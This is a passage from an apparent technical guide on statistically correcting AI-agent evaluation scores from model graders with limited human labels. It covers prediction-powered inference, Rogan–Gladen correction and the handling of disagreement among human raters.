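The estimates are identical because the grader passed 66% of both sets. If it had passed 70% of the 1,000 graded runs, the estimates would be 60%, 62.1%, 64% and 66.7%.

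A random sample of 200 runs can contain slightly more bad runs than usual by chance. A lower grader pass rate on the labelled runs than on the others suggests this, but not reliably, because the grader makes mistakes. People passed 82% of the labelled runs that the grader passed (108 / 132) and 18% of those it failed (12 / 68), so a difference of 1 point in the grader's pass rate predicts a difference of about 0.64 points in the human pass rate. The best weight for the difference in the grader's pass rate is a little lower, 0.64 × 1,000 / 1,200, or 0.53, because the grader's pass rate on the 1,000 unlabelled runs is also an estimate.

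The variance grows with the square of the distance from this best weight. Human labels alone are 0.53 away and the untuned method is 0.47 away, so their margins of error are nearly the same. Rogan–Gladen is 1.13 away. Its weight would be right if the two sets of runs really differed in quality, but in a random sample it overcorrects for chance differences between them.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this order holds beyond the example. For pass/fail labels on a random sample, untuned prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. No other standard estimator has a lower variance than the tuned version.

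Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 10% of the votes as labels and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen (almost useless), 0.35 to 0.44 with the untuned method and 0.27 to 0.30 with the tuned one. They don't compare these widths with those from human labels alone, but the usual formula gives about 0.24 to 0.26 for 41 to 49 labels, so the judges seem to have added nothing here. The tuned method is guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone only in large samples, because its weight is itself an estimate.

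*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each agent or condition, and Arawjo's software does not apply a correction with fewer than 15. A small sample can also be misleading because it may contain no grader errors. If the grader agrees with people on all 30 labelled runs, prediction-powered inference treats the grader as perfect, although its true disagreement rate could be nearly 10%. To account for this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented runs to the labelled set, one that the grader wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails.

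Correcting scores on a scale takes more labels than correcting binary scores. To extend Rogan–Gladen to a scale from 1 to 5, the evaluator must estimate how often the grader gives each score to runs of each true quality, which takes 20 rates instead of two. Prediction-powered inference works on scales without modification, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that its intervals become narrower if the evaluator also estimates the average human score for each grader score, since an increase from 2 to 3 by the grader may not correspond to the same change in human score as an increase from 1 to 2.

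### How many labels a grader can save

The tuned correction makes the shop's 200 labels as informative as about 294 labels without a grader. Arawjo gives the formula:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all runs))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels, and "all runs" includes the labelled ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.385 and there are 1,200 runs. With unlimited graded runs, the figure would rise only to 325. For a margin of 3 points, the shop would need about 1,020 labels without the grader and still about 630 with it.

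Arawjo concludes from his simulations that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, which multiplies the effective number of labels by about 1.5, and not worth using if ρ² is below 0.2. For pass/fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. Some current judges fall short of these thresholds when predicting human preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same chatbot answer as people in 68% of 39,716 comparisons. If wins and errors were evenly split between the two sides, ρ² would be about 0.13, and the judge would increase the effective number of labels by at most 16%.

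In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a limit on how much a grader can reduce human labelling for strong agents. If the grader's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the agent's pass rate, an unbiased correction can at most double the effective number of labels, so at least half of the human labelling is still needed.

For pass/fail verdicts, the proof depends on only three numbers: the agent's true pass rate and the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, gives the lowest possible variance for an unbiased estimate of the pass rate when the other two numbers are unknown. Dorner and colleagues calculated this bound and found that it equals the variance of tuned prediction-powered inference. Therefore, no unbiased method can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor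 of more than 1 / (1 − ρ²).

If the grader is no more accurate than the agent, ρ² is largest when the grader catches every bad run and makes all its mistakes on good ones. Suppose an agent passes 90 of 100 runs and the grader judges 90 correctly. The grader fails all 10 bad runs but also 10 good ones, so only half of its fail verdicts are correct. This gives a ρ² of 0.44 and multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1.8. As the agent's pass rate and the grader's accuracy both approach 100%, ρ² approaches 0.5 and the multiplier approaches 2.

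High agreement doesn't guarantee even a small saving. As in the earlier example of chance agreement, a grader that passes 90% of runs at random can reach 82% agreement if the agent's true pass rate is also 90%. The grader's average would be correct, but ρ would be zero, so the evaluator would learn nothing from its verdicts. Confirming that average would take enough human labels to measure the pass rate directly.

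The limit applies when judging is about as hard as doing the task, but in agent evaluation, judging may be much easier for a grader that has the right answers. Ning and colleagues gave their grader the user's hidden wishes, and its agreement with human labels reached a kappa of 0.94. When the grader and people pass similar shares of runs, ρ is close to kappa, so such a grader could make each human label worth about eight. More generally, if the grader makes half as many errors as the agent has failures, the limit rises from two to four.

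Dorner and colleagues also assume that the evaluator samples runs uniformly. Correcting each type of task separately could save more labels, since a grader that is weaker than the agent overall may be stronger on some tasks. They checked this on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Even when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded two in only six subjects. Across their three benchmarks, the multiplier for a whole benchmark exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models they tested are old, but the proof doesn't depend on model generation. As agents approach a 100% pass rate on a benchmark, the limit applies to more graders.

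### Allocating the labels

The variance formula for Rogan–Gladen has separate terms for passing and failing runs, so an evaluator with a fixed budget can choose how many of each to label. Lee and colleagues recommend first labelling a small pilot set, such as ten runs of each kind, and then aiming for this ratio:

failing / passing ≈ (1 / raw rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

In the example, the ratio of failing to passing runs is 0.89, which gives 94 failing and 106 passing runs instead of 80 and 120. This reduces the margin from 9.9 points to 9.7.

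The gain can be larger than this, but only compared with an equal split, the alternative Lee and colleagues tested. For an agent with a true pass rate of 10%, labelling 100 passing and 100 failing runs gives a margin of 14.4 points, and their ratio reduces it to 12.1. An ordinary random sample, with about 180 failing and 20 passing runs, gives 11.4. Their ratio is an approximation for graders with sensitivity and specificity close to 1, and this grader isn't accurate enough for it.

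Choosing the ratio of good to bad runs in the labelled set is practical mainly when there is an archive of labelled runs, because the evaluator can't tell whether a run is good until someone has labelled it. The resulting set also no longer reflects the agent's pass rate and can't be used for the other methods without weights, so a random sample is the better default. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most prediction-powered methods assume a fixed sampling scheme, so an evaluator who uses earlier labels to choose which run to label next needs a different method.

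### Comparing agents when error rates differ

If a grader had the same sensitivity and specificity for every agent, its raw rates would be wrong but would rank the agents correctly, given enough runs. Dorner and colleagues showed this with a simulated judge that gave the correct answer to only 60% of MMLU questions and chose a wrong answer at random for the rest. It ranked ten leading models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly, but as a judge it put the same models in the wrong order because its errors were not random.

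A ranking can reverse when the grader is more lenient with one agent than another. In this invented example, agent B ends its runs with more confident language, and the grader gives it credit for this:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 60% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Grader's specificity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Raw pass rate | 65.5% | 73% |
| Corrected with average error rates (0.9 and 0.7) | 59% | 72% |
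| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 70% | 60% |

The grader matches human labels on more than 80% of each agent's runs but ranks the wrong agent first. Correcting both agents' scores with the same average error rates widens B's false lead from 7.5 points to 12.5. Any shared correction keeps the agents in the same order, so detecting the reversal requires human labels for each agent. If a grader matches human labels on 90% of an agent's runs, the agent's reported score can still be off by up to 10 points in either direction, so the ranking is certain to be right only for agents whose scores differ by more than 20 points.

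Dorner and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, in which a judge reverses the whole ranking. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and every model being evaluated gets right all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. On the questions it gets wrong, the judge marks correct answers wrong and incorrect answers right, so the more questions a model gets right, the lower its score.

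Arawjo shows how a grader can make groups appear to differ when they don't. He used 860 student essays on four topics, and trained raters had given the topics about equal scores (p = 0.47). He averaged the scores of six model judges, whose weighted kappa with the raters was 0.66 on a labelled sample. The judges scored essays on one topic too generously, and an ordinary test on their scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). With 30 labelled essays per topic, a prediction-powered version of the test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test reported a difference 5% of the time, the expected rate of false alarms.

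A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a synthetic example by Arawjo, a new prompt made a model's feedback shorter and raised its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25. A judge that preferred longer text gave the two versions almost the same score. After correction with 15 labels per version, the new prompt scored 1.4 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.3).

Comparing two agents precisely takes many labels if each agent is labelled separately. If the shop labelled 200 runs for each of two agents similar to the one in the main example, the tuned margin on the difference between them would be about 8 points. With 100 labels each, it would be about 11. Labelling both agents' runs on the same tasks usually narrows the margin, because some tasks are hard for both agents and that difficulty cancels out in the comparison.

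### When the labelled runs differ from the new ones

Companies often label one set of runs and reuse the labels for later versions of an agent. The labelled runs are then no longer a random sample of the runs being scored, and the methods give different answers. Suppose the shop applies its 200 old labels to a new version of the agent. In one scenario, the new version is better but the grader's error rates haven't changed. In the other, the new version is no better, but it fails in subtler ways, so the grader's specificity drops from 0.7 to 0.5:

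| | Agent improves, grader's error rates unchanged | Agent unchanged, grader's specificity drops |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 60% |
| Raw rate | 78% | 74% |
| Human labels alone | 60% | 60% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 66% | 64% |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 72% | 68% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80% | 73% |

Rogan–Gladen is exactly right in the first scenario and has the largest error of the corrections in the second. It attributes any change in the grader's pass rate to the agent. Prediction-powered inference attributes only part of the change to the agent, and the change does not affect an estimate based on human labels alone.

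Lee and colleagues simulated the first scenario by keeping the true pass rate of the test runs at 50% and varying the rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, while prediction-powered inference and the labelled set's own pass rate became biased. With error rates like those in the example, untuned prediction-powered inference would be off by 10 points at either extreme. The Rogan–Gladen estimate therefore has an advantage when an evaluator has to reuse old labels.

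However, the result depends on sensitivity and specificity being the same for both sets of runs. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both, but a grader's error rates also depend on the runs it judges. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 when Claude Opus 4 was compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.44 when it was compared with Qwen3-235B. Each estimate comes from about 25 labels, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the gap is too wide for an evaluator to assume constant rates.

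Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of a response could break the assumption, and suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. This helps only if the evaluator knows which feature matters. When a new version of the agent comes out, labeling a fresh random sample of its runs and using the tuned method is safer. If that isn't possible, even 30 new labels could reveal a large change in the grader's errors, though not a small one.

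### Repeated runs of the same task

Several attempts at one task are not independent, so the margins above are too narrow for a labelled set that contains them. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent runs is

runs / (1 + (attempts per task − 1) × correlation between attempts)

If the 200 labelled runs are ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, they give about as much information as 36 independent runs. The margin of error from human labels alone then grows from 6.8 points to about 16. Likewise, if the 1,000 graded runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, they give about as much information as 180 independent runs.

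The evaluator should spread the labels across tasks, for example by labelling one attempt at each of 200 tasks. If several attempts at the same task are labelled, the evaluator can average the human-minus-grader difference within each task and calculate the margin of error from the variation between tasks. Arawjo's software can't yet combine prediction-powered correction with repeated runs, so the evaluator has to do this separately. Repeated attempts help measure an agent's consistency, but they can't replace a wider range of tasks.

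### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods estimate the pass rate the human raters would have given if they had labelled every run. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human evaluation as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which proposes another way to audit model verdicts with a limited number of labels, doesn't fully model errors in human labels either.

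Random mistakes by human raters have a limited effect on the corrected score. If raters give the wrong label to 5% of good runs and 5% of bad ones, a true success rate of 60% is measured as 59%. The mistakes also make the labels correlate less with the grader's verdicts, so using the grader saves fewer human labels.

Rater mistakes are more serious when they all go in one direction. Suppose the shop's raters pass every good run but also pass 20% of bad ones. If they pass 60% of runs overall, the true rate is 50%, and all four methods overestimate it by 10 points. More labels would narrow the margin of error without removing this bias. When the grader correctly fails a run that a rater passed, the correction counts this as a grader error and raises the score. If the grader passes the same bad runs as the raters, its correlation with them rises and the margin narrows, but the estimate is no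 closer to the truth.

Human raters also make mistakes. Raters in the study by Thakur and colleagues overlooked evidence in long passages, and Seo and colleagues found wrong labels in established datasets. An evaluator can estimate the raters' error rates by having experts carefully recheck a random sample of their labels, including runs on which the raters and the grader agreed. If each run has a single correct label, the Rogan–Gladen formula can then correct the raters' score too. For example, if the raters have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.8, their score of 60% becomes (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (1 + 0.8 − 1), or 50%.

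## Keeping disagreements as evidence

Correcting the raters' errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula makes sense only if each run has a single correct label. But on some runs, informed people who read the same evidence carefully still disagree. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' study, for example, eight people judged the same ten conversations and were divided on four. Evaluators usually reduce such votes to one label before comparing a grader with people, so a 5–3 vote counts the same as an 8–0 vote.

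### Five causes of disagreement

Suppose the shop's criterion is "The final message gives the customer a fair account of the refund". The refund tool returned "pending", and the agent wrote "the refund has been issued". A rater passes the message and the grader fails it, or the other way round. There are at least five possible causes:

| Cause | In the refund case | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
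| Human slip | The rater didn't notice "pending" | The same rater changes the label on a fresh reading, without seeing the grader's verdict |
| Grader error | The grader cites a tool result that concerns another order | The cited passage doesn't support the verdict, and people who recheck the run reject it |
| Unclear criterion | One side takes "fair" to mean literally correct, the other to mean not misleading | The two sides paraphrase the criterion differently, and agree once the evaluator rewords it |
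| Different evidence | The rater looked up the refund in the database, and the grader saw only the record of the run | The disagreement disappears when both have the same material |
| Different standards | Both know that "pending" means the shop has sent the money and the bank hasn't credited it. One accepts "issued", and the other thinks the customer will expect the money today | Each side keeps its label after all the other checks, and can explain the other's reasoning |

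It makes sense to first compare the evidence that the judge and the person had, since that requires no new labels. The judge in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, for example, reads only the record of the run, so it can't verify a database change that the record doesn't show. A person with access to the database could rightly overrule it, even though both had correctly judged the evidence they had.

An unclear criterion may need more context or a definition. The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no good definition. If a customer with two orders writes "Cancel my order", the request is ambiguous, and more context would show which order they mean. "Fair account" is vague, so the shop has to define it.

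Attributing a disagreement to different standards requires ruling out the other explanations first, so the diagnosis is only as reliable as those checks. A disagreement can also have several causes. A rater may overlook the word "pending" and also have a lenient view of what counts as fair, so pointing out the oversight won't change the label.

Running the grader several times helps to find unstable verdicts. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* does this for every subgoal of a task and calculates how much the score varies between the grader's attempts. For one airline task, the score didn't vary for most of the agent's runs, but it varied a good deal for two. In one of them, the agent had invented a price of $2,613, above the actual cost, and so never made the booking. The paper's software uses inconsistent verdicts, along with consistent failures, to look for the agent's mistakes. It can't detect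 a wrong pass that the grader gives every time, because that looks the same as a correct one.

The grader is often not at fault in a disagreement. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, the model had clearly erred in only a fifth of the disputed examples that people reviewed, although nobody reviewed the cases where its reasoning seemed unsound.

### Two graders with the same score

In an invented example, three raters label each of 200 runs. They are unanimous on 150 and split 2–1 on the other 50. Two graders each differ from the majority label on 30 runs:

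| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the majority on unanimous runs | 5 of 150 | 25 of 150 |
| Differs from the majority on split runs | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Agreement with the majority label | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement with one rater picked at random | 85% | 78% |

An evaluator who has kept only the majority labels can't tell the graders apart. Calculating the last row requires the individual votes. On a split run, a grader matches two of the three raters if it agrees with the majority and one if it agrees with the minority. Two raters picked at random agree on 83% of runs, so A agrees with a rater slightly more often than another rater would, and B less often.

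Grader B contradicts all three raters on 25 runs, which is hard to justify. The number of errors A made depends on why the raters split. If both labels were reasonable on the split runs, A made 5 clear errors and B made 25. If the dissenting raters made mistakes, the majority was usually right, and most of A's 25 differences from the majority on those runs are errors too. A matched the majority on half of the split runs, about as often as a coin toss would, so the votes are no evidence that A grades the difficult cases well.

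### The argument for keeping the votes, and the objections

The argument has three premises:

1. Disagreement among raters carries information about the run, the criterion or the raters.
2. Replacing the votes with one label destroys this information.
3. Later decisions need it, such as which grader to use or which criterion to rewrite.

If all three premises are true, the evaluator should keep the individual votes. The premise that a single label loses information is clearly true, because a "pass" could come from a 3–0 or a 2–1 vote. The other two are easier to dispute.

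A critic might reply that disagreement is mostly noise, and the example is consistent with that. If every run has one correct label and each rater independently gets 9.2% of labels wrong, three raters will split on about 25% of runs, as they did here. The majority would then be right on about 91% of the split runs, so the evaluator would lose little by keeping only the majority label.

But the evaluator needs the votes to find out whether this is so, because they show which runs to relabel. The same raters can label the 50 split runs again a few weeks later, without seeing their first labels. If the splits came from random slips, about 38 of the 50 runs should be unanimous this time. If the raters have different standards, they will mostly repeat their votes and the runs will stay split. The test isn't perfect, because a rater can miss evidence buried deep in a long run both times, but it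 separates the two explanations far better than a guess.

The objection about cost is stronger. Storing votes is almost free, but collecting three labels per run adds to the labeling bill. With a budget of 600 labels, the shop could have three people label each of 200 runs or one person label each of 600. At a pass rate of about 63%, the 95% margin of error would be 5.8 points with 200 runs and 3.9 points with 600. An evaluator who wants only a pass rate should therefore label more runs once each. However, single labels don't measure how often people disagree, so a good compromise is to collect one label on most runs and extra labels on a random subset.

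Some decisions need a single number, such as whether a shop should release a new version of its agent or how to rank agents on a leaderboard. The number depends on the rule for counting split runs. Suppose that the raters in the example unanimously passed 100 runs and unanimously failed 50, and that 30 of the 50 split runs had two votes to pass. The pass rate is 65% by majority, 63% if each run counts as the fraction of raters who passed it, and 50% if all three raters must pass a run. The shop might want unanimity for an identity check and a majority for tone. It can calculate all three rates if it keeps the individual votes, but only the 65% if it keeps just the majority labels.

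### Human label variation

In 2015, before language models were used as graders, Aroyo and Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement among people labeling text for machine learning is informative. They listed seven "myths" about labeling, including that each example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that experts give better labels. In their own work, groups of crowd workers marked medical relations in sentences, such as whether a drug treats a disease. Aroyo and Welty kept every answer for each sentence and measured how strongly the group supported each relation. They attributed disagreement to the worker, the sentence or the available labels, which correspond roughly to the rater, the run and the criterion in agent evaluation.

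Another myth they identified is that more detailed guidelines solve the problem of disagreement. They argued that strict guidelines can make annotators agree without making the labels better, because the rules settle cases that the text leaves open. This is still the main dispute with evaluators who want to refine every task until people agree.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that arise because people reasonably disagree, a judgment is subjective, or an item has several plausible answers. Plank argued that this variation affects data collection, model training and evaluation, and that researchers wrongly treat it as noise to minimize. She does not deny that annotators also make mistakes, so the practical difficulty is separating mistakes from legitimate variation.

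### Forcing a choice or allowing several

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to model graders in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They address rating indeterminacy, where more than one rating of an item is reasonable under the instructions. A standard form uses what they call forced choice, in which the rater must pick one option. They propose asking instead for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. For a pass-or-fail criterion, the response set can be "pass", "fail" or both.

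They separate the votes an evaluator sees into three components. The stable response set is what a rater would consistently endorse after careful work. Slips can change this into a different reported set. Finally, a rater who considers both options reasonable has to pick one. In their notation, the distribution of votes for an item is

O = F(Eθ*)

where θ* (theta) is the distribution of stable response sets, E contains the probabilities of reporting each set given the stable one, and F contains the probabilities of picking each option given the reported set.

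Here is an invented case in which 100 people judge whether "the refund has been issued" is a fair account:

| | Only pass is reasonable | Only fail is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable view | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Reported after slips | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Ten of the people who would accept both labels overlook the case for passing and report only "fail". The other 40 still accept both, but the form requires one answer, and 30 of them choose "fail", perhaps out of caution. The vote is 40 to pass and 60 to fail, so the majority label is "fail", although 80 of the 100 people would accept a pass on careful reflection.

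Suppose a grader has the same stable views as people and makes no slips, but picks "pass" four times out of five when both labels seem reasonable. It passes the message 70% of the time, so it seems to disagree with people. Another grader never regards both labels as reasonable and passes such messages 40% of the time. Its votes match the human votes, but its views are quite different. A comparison of forced choices would favour this second grader, even though the first shares people's views.

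Guerdan and colleagues also examine what the evaluator will use the grader for, such as filtering the outputs that users see or estimating how common a property is, as with an agent's pass rate. Both uses need a cut-off for the share of raters who must support a label. With a 50% cut-off, the forced choices in the example do not support a pass (40%), but the response sets do (80%). The response sets also support a fail, which 70 people consider reasonable. The evaluator has to decide whether to count only the label each rater picks or every label the rater finds reasonable. A company that filters harmful content may well want to block anything that many people could reasonably call harmful.

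The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports experiments with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. This loss matters only to an evaluator who cares which ratings are reasonable. Forced-choice labels are still the right ones to collect for predicting the single option people will pick.

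The framework assumes that on a given item all raters make mistakes at the same rate, and that all who accept the same options choose between them in the same way. Guerdan and colleagues make the first assumption for simplicity, but it is doubtful where some raters are much more careful than others. They also point out that existing evaluations contain only forced choices. To recover response sets from these, an evaluator needs to know how many of the people who chose "fail" would also have accepted "pass". In the example, half of the 60 who chose "fail" at the reporting stage would have, but an evaluator could not tell this from their votes.

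Their argument also affects the corrections in the previous section. Guerdan and colleagues say their findings call the reliability of prediction-powered inference into question, because the method relies on human ratings. This is a fair warning about how to interpret its results. The method still estimates the pass rate that people would give on the same form, but a different form can produce a different rate.

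An evaluator can collect much of the missing information by adding a "both reasonable" option and telling raters to choose it whenever pass and fail are both defensible. How the evaluator handles those answers matters just as much.

### How disagreement disappears from published results

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counted a case as agreement with the judge whenever raters marked it ambiguous. It reports kappas from 0.60 to 0.94 for eight combinations of agent and benchmark, each with 27 to 42 subgoals, but not the number of ambiguous cases.

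In samples this small, a few such cases can matter a great deal. Suppose a judge and a person agree on 30 of 40 subgoals and disagree on 4, and the person marks 6 as ambiguous. With plausible numbers of passes and fails, the same labels give three very different results:

| Treatment of the 6 ambiguous subgoals | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Count as agreement | 90% | 0.79 |
| Leave out | 88% | 0.74 |
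| Count as disagreement | 75% | 0.47 |

None of these is the correct figure. Counting ambiguous cases as disagreement is too harsh if either verdict was acceptable, and leaving them out restricts the result to easier cases. Publishing the number of ambiguous cases would let readers calculate all three figures.

Discussion between annotators can remove disagreement before anyone records it. In *PQR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for realistic questions that a shopping assistant answers badly. A panel of three models judged the answers and kept only the faults that at least two of them identified. To check the panel, three experts from e-commerce companies scored 30 answers for helpfulness from 0 to 2. The main text describes their labels as majority votes, but according to the appendix, the experts discussed each case until they agreed.

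The panel agreed with the experts on 23 of the 30 answers (77%). With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 88%. The consensus scores don't show whether the seven mismatches were obvious mistakes by the models or cases the experts had argued over for some time. Some disagreement among the experts is likely, because domain experts who rated the realism and relevance of questions in the same study had an average Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among several raters) of only 0.5.

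A consensus score can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. In the guidelines that Lu and colleagues gave their experts, an answer earns a 1 if it merely restates the question or if it covers only part of it. Two experts could agree on a 1 for different reasons, and a developer would need to know which fault to fix. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, reported agreement from before and after their annotators' discussions, so readers of *FaithBench* know that the annotators disagreed a good deal before settling on the final labels.

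### Should experts agree, or should the task change?

Anthropic takes a stricter view of disagreement. In its guide, it describes a good task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. It recommends refining tasks that the experts couldn't pass themselves and warns that ambiguous specifications make scores noisy. Vague rubrics cause the same problem for model graders.

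Disagreement between a person and an automatic grader can reveal a fault in the task. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work in a command line, asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests looked for it in one particular location. Some tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, told agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction lost credit and did worse than models that ignored it. In these cases, a person reading the instructions would disagree with the grader, and the right response is to fix the task.

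The rise in Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score from 42% to 95%, described earlier, had several causes. The rejection of "96.12" was a grader error. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, which made the grading criterion unclear. Other tasks had random elements, so nobody could have reproduced the expected result exactly. The new scaffold, the software through which a model acts as an agent, changed what the agent could do, which is unrelated to grading. The 53-point increase therefore doesn't measure how wrong the original grader was.

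An evaluator with complete records could divide such an increase into parts:

1. Rescore the original runs with the repaired grader. The change in the score comes from grading alone.
2. Run the original scaffold on the reworded tasks. Any further change comes from the task descriptions, apart from ordinary variation between runs.
3. Run the new scaffold on the same tasks. The rest of the increase comes from the scaffold, again apart from variation between runs.

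These examples support keeping disagreements as much as refining tasks, since someone has to notice a disagreement and find its cause before repairing anything. Two experts may also be too few to reveal a disagreement. If 30% of qualified people would fail a run and the rest would pass it, two picked at random will agree 58% of the time, while five will be unanimous only 17% of the time.

Refinement can't resolve every disagreement. Anthropic acknowledges that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and that a market scan and a scientific report need different standards. If an evaluator dropped such tasks, the test would cover mainly work that is easy to judge, and an agent's score would be weak evidence of how well it does on the tasks that were dropped.

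Whether to refine a criterion depends largely on who has the authority to set the standard. The shop sets its own refund policy, so if raters disagree about whether the agent must check a customer's identity before a refund, the shop should write a clear rule and have the runs relabelled. However, the shop can't decide how customers will understand "the refund has been issued". If it told raters to fail the phrase, they would agree, but the phrase would still be clear to some customers and mislead others. For a criterion like this, the share of people who object is part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

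### Adjudication and anchoring

Many evaluators settle disagreements by adjudication, which means discussion or a decision by a further rater. This often works for slips, because someone can point to the evidence that another person missed, but it works less well for differences of standards. If opinion on a run is evenly divided, asking a third person produces a 2–1 majority, but which side wins is a matter of chance. The further rater may also reject both labels, as happened for 18% of the disputed pairs in the check by Thakur and colleagues.

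A confident or senior person may win a discussion without having the better argument, and a model's written explanation can have a similar influence. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgment when it had preferred a different answer from theirs. People called the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

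Some of these people had probably overlooked an error that GPT-4 pointed out. Others may have given way to a fluent explanation because of anchoring, the tendency to shift one's opinion towards one already seen. We can't tell these explanations apart from the two percentages. But the gap between the percentages shows that in about four cases in ten, people considered GPT-4's judgment reasonable and still kept their own choice. Rating indeterminacy would produce this pattern, although politeness towards the model could also account for some of it.

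Anchoring is a plausible explanation because it has appeared elsewhere. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators often adopted a model's suggestions, and their labels then made the model look better. If raters reconsider only the runs where they disagree with the grader, changes can only raise agreement. Suppose a grader agrees with people on 80% of runs, and people then switch to the grader's label on 34% of the rest. Agreement rises to about 87%, although the grader hasn't improved.

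An evaluator can reduce these problems by organising adjudication as follows:

1. Save every rater's first label and reason before anyone sees another opinion.
2. Give the adjudicator the best reason for each label, in random order, without revealing which came from the model. Rewriting both in the same style makes the source harder to guess.
3. Include some runs on which the grader and the raters agreed, with an argument for the opposite label. If adjudicators switch about as often on these runs, the arguments are probably persuading them regardless of merit.
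4. Let the adjudicator answer "both reasonable".
5. Store the decision beside the original labels instead of replacing them.

Some of the reversed arguments will expose mistakes that the raters and the grader shared, so a person who hasn't read the arguments should recheck the evidence on any run where the adjudicator switches. Those runs are useful because an ordinary review of disagreements would have missed them.

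### What to record

A record should contain enough for another evaluator to repeat the comparison and question the diagnosis. For the refund message, it could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run, task and agent | Run 417, version 3 of the cancellation task, and the agent's model, scaffold and settings |
| Criterion | "The final message gives the customer a fair account of the refund", version 2 |
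| Evidence | Everyone, including the grader, had the full run and the tool's documentation, but no database access |
| First labels | Rater 1: pass. Rater 2: fail. Rater 3: pass |
| Other reasonable labels | Rater 3 would also accept a fail |
| Reasons | Rater 2: the customer will expect the money today |
| Exposure | No rater had seen another verdict |
| Grader | Model, prompt version and settings, with a fail on 5 of 5 attempts and its stated reasons |
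| Suspected cause | Different standards, because raters 1 and 2 gave the same labels three weeks later |
| Adjudication | "Both reasonable", with the method, the adjudicator and the date |
| Scoring rule | Majority of first labels |

Raters can stay anonymous, but each should have a permanent code. Without one, nobody can tell whether the same rater is always the strict one, or measure how well raters agree. Mukherjee and colleagues had this problem with the health benchmark, which had merged the labels of its 15 annotators. Each label should also include the version of the criterion used, because raters' standards can drift as they read more runs, and a label from before a change isn't comparable with one from after it.

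The suspected cause of a disagreement should remain in a separate field that anyone can revise. If the evaluator deletes a dissenting vote as a slip, later readers can't check that decision. It is also tempting to classify inconvenient votes as slips, so the record should state the test used for each diagnosis.

### Reporting a score as a range

An evaluator who keeps the individual votes can report how much of the score depends on split runs. In the example with 200 runs, the raters unanimously passed 100, unanimously failed 50 and split on 50. The pass rate is 50% if every split run counts as a fail and 75% if every one counts as a pass. The shop could report the majority-vote pass rate of 65% along with this range.

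Unlike a confidence interval, this range won't narrow with more labelled runs if people continue to disagree on a quarter of them, though clearer criteria might narrow it. Sampling uncertainty adds a 95% margin of about 7 points at the lower end and 6 at the upper end. Labelling more runs would reduce that margin, so the report should keep it separate from the range.

The width of the range also depends on the number of raters. With the 9.2% slip rate from before, three raters would split on a quarter of runs through slips alone, and eight raters would split on 54%. A study with more raters would report a wider range even if its criteria were just as clear. The evaluator should therefore state how many people labelled each run and give the full distribution of votes. It also helps to publish a second range covering only the runs that remain split after raters relabel them blind.

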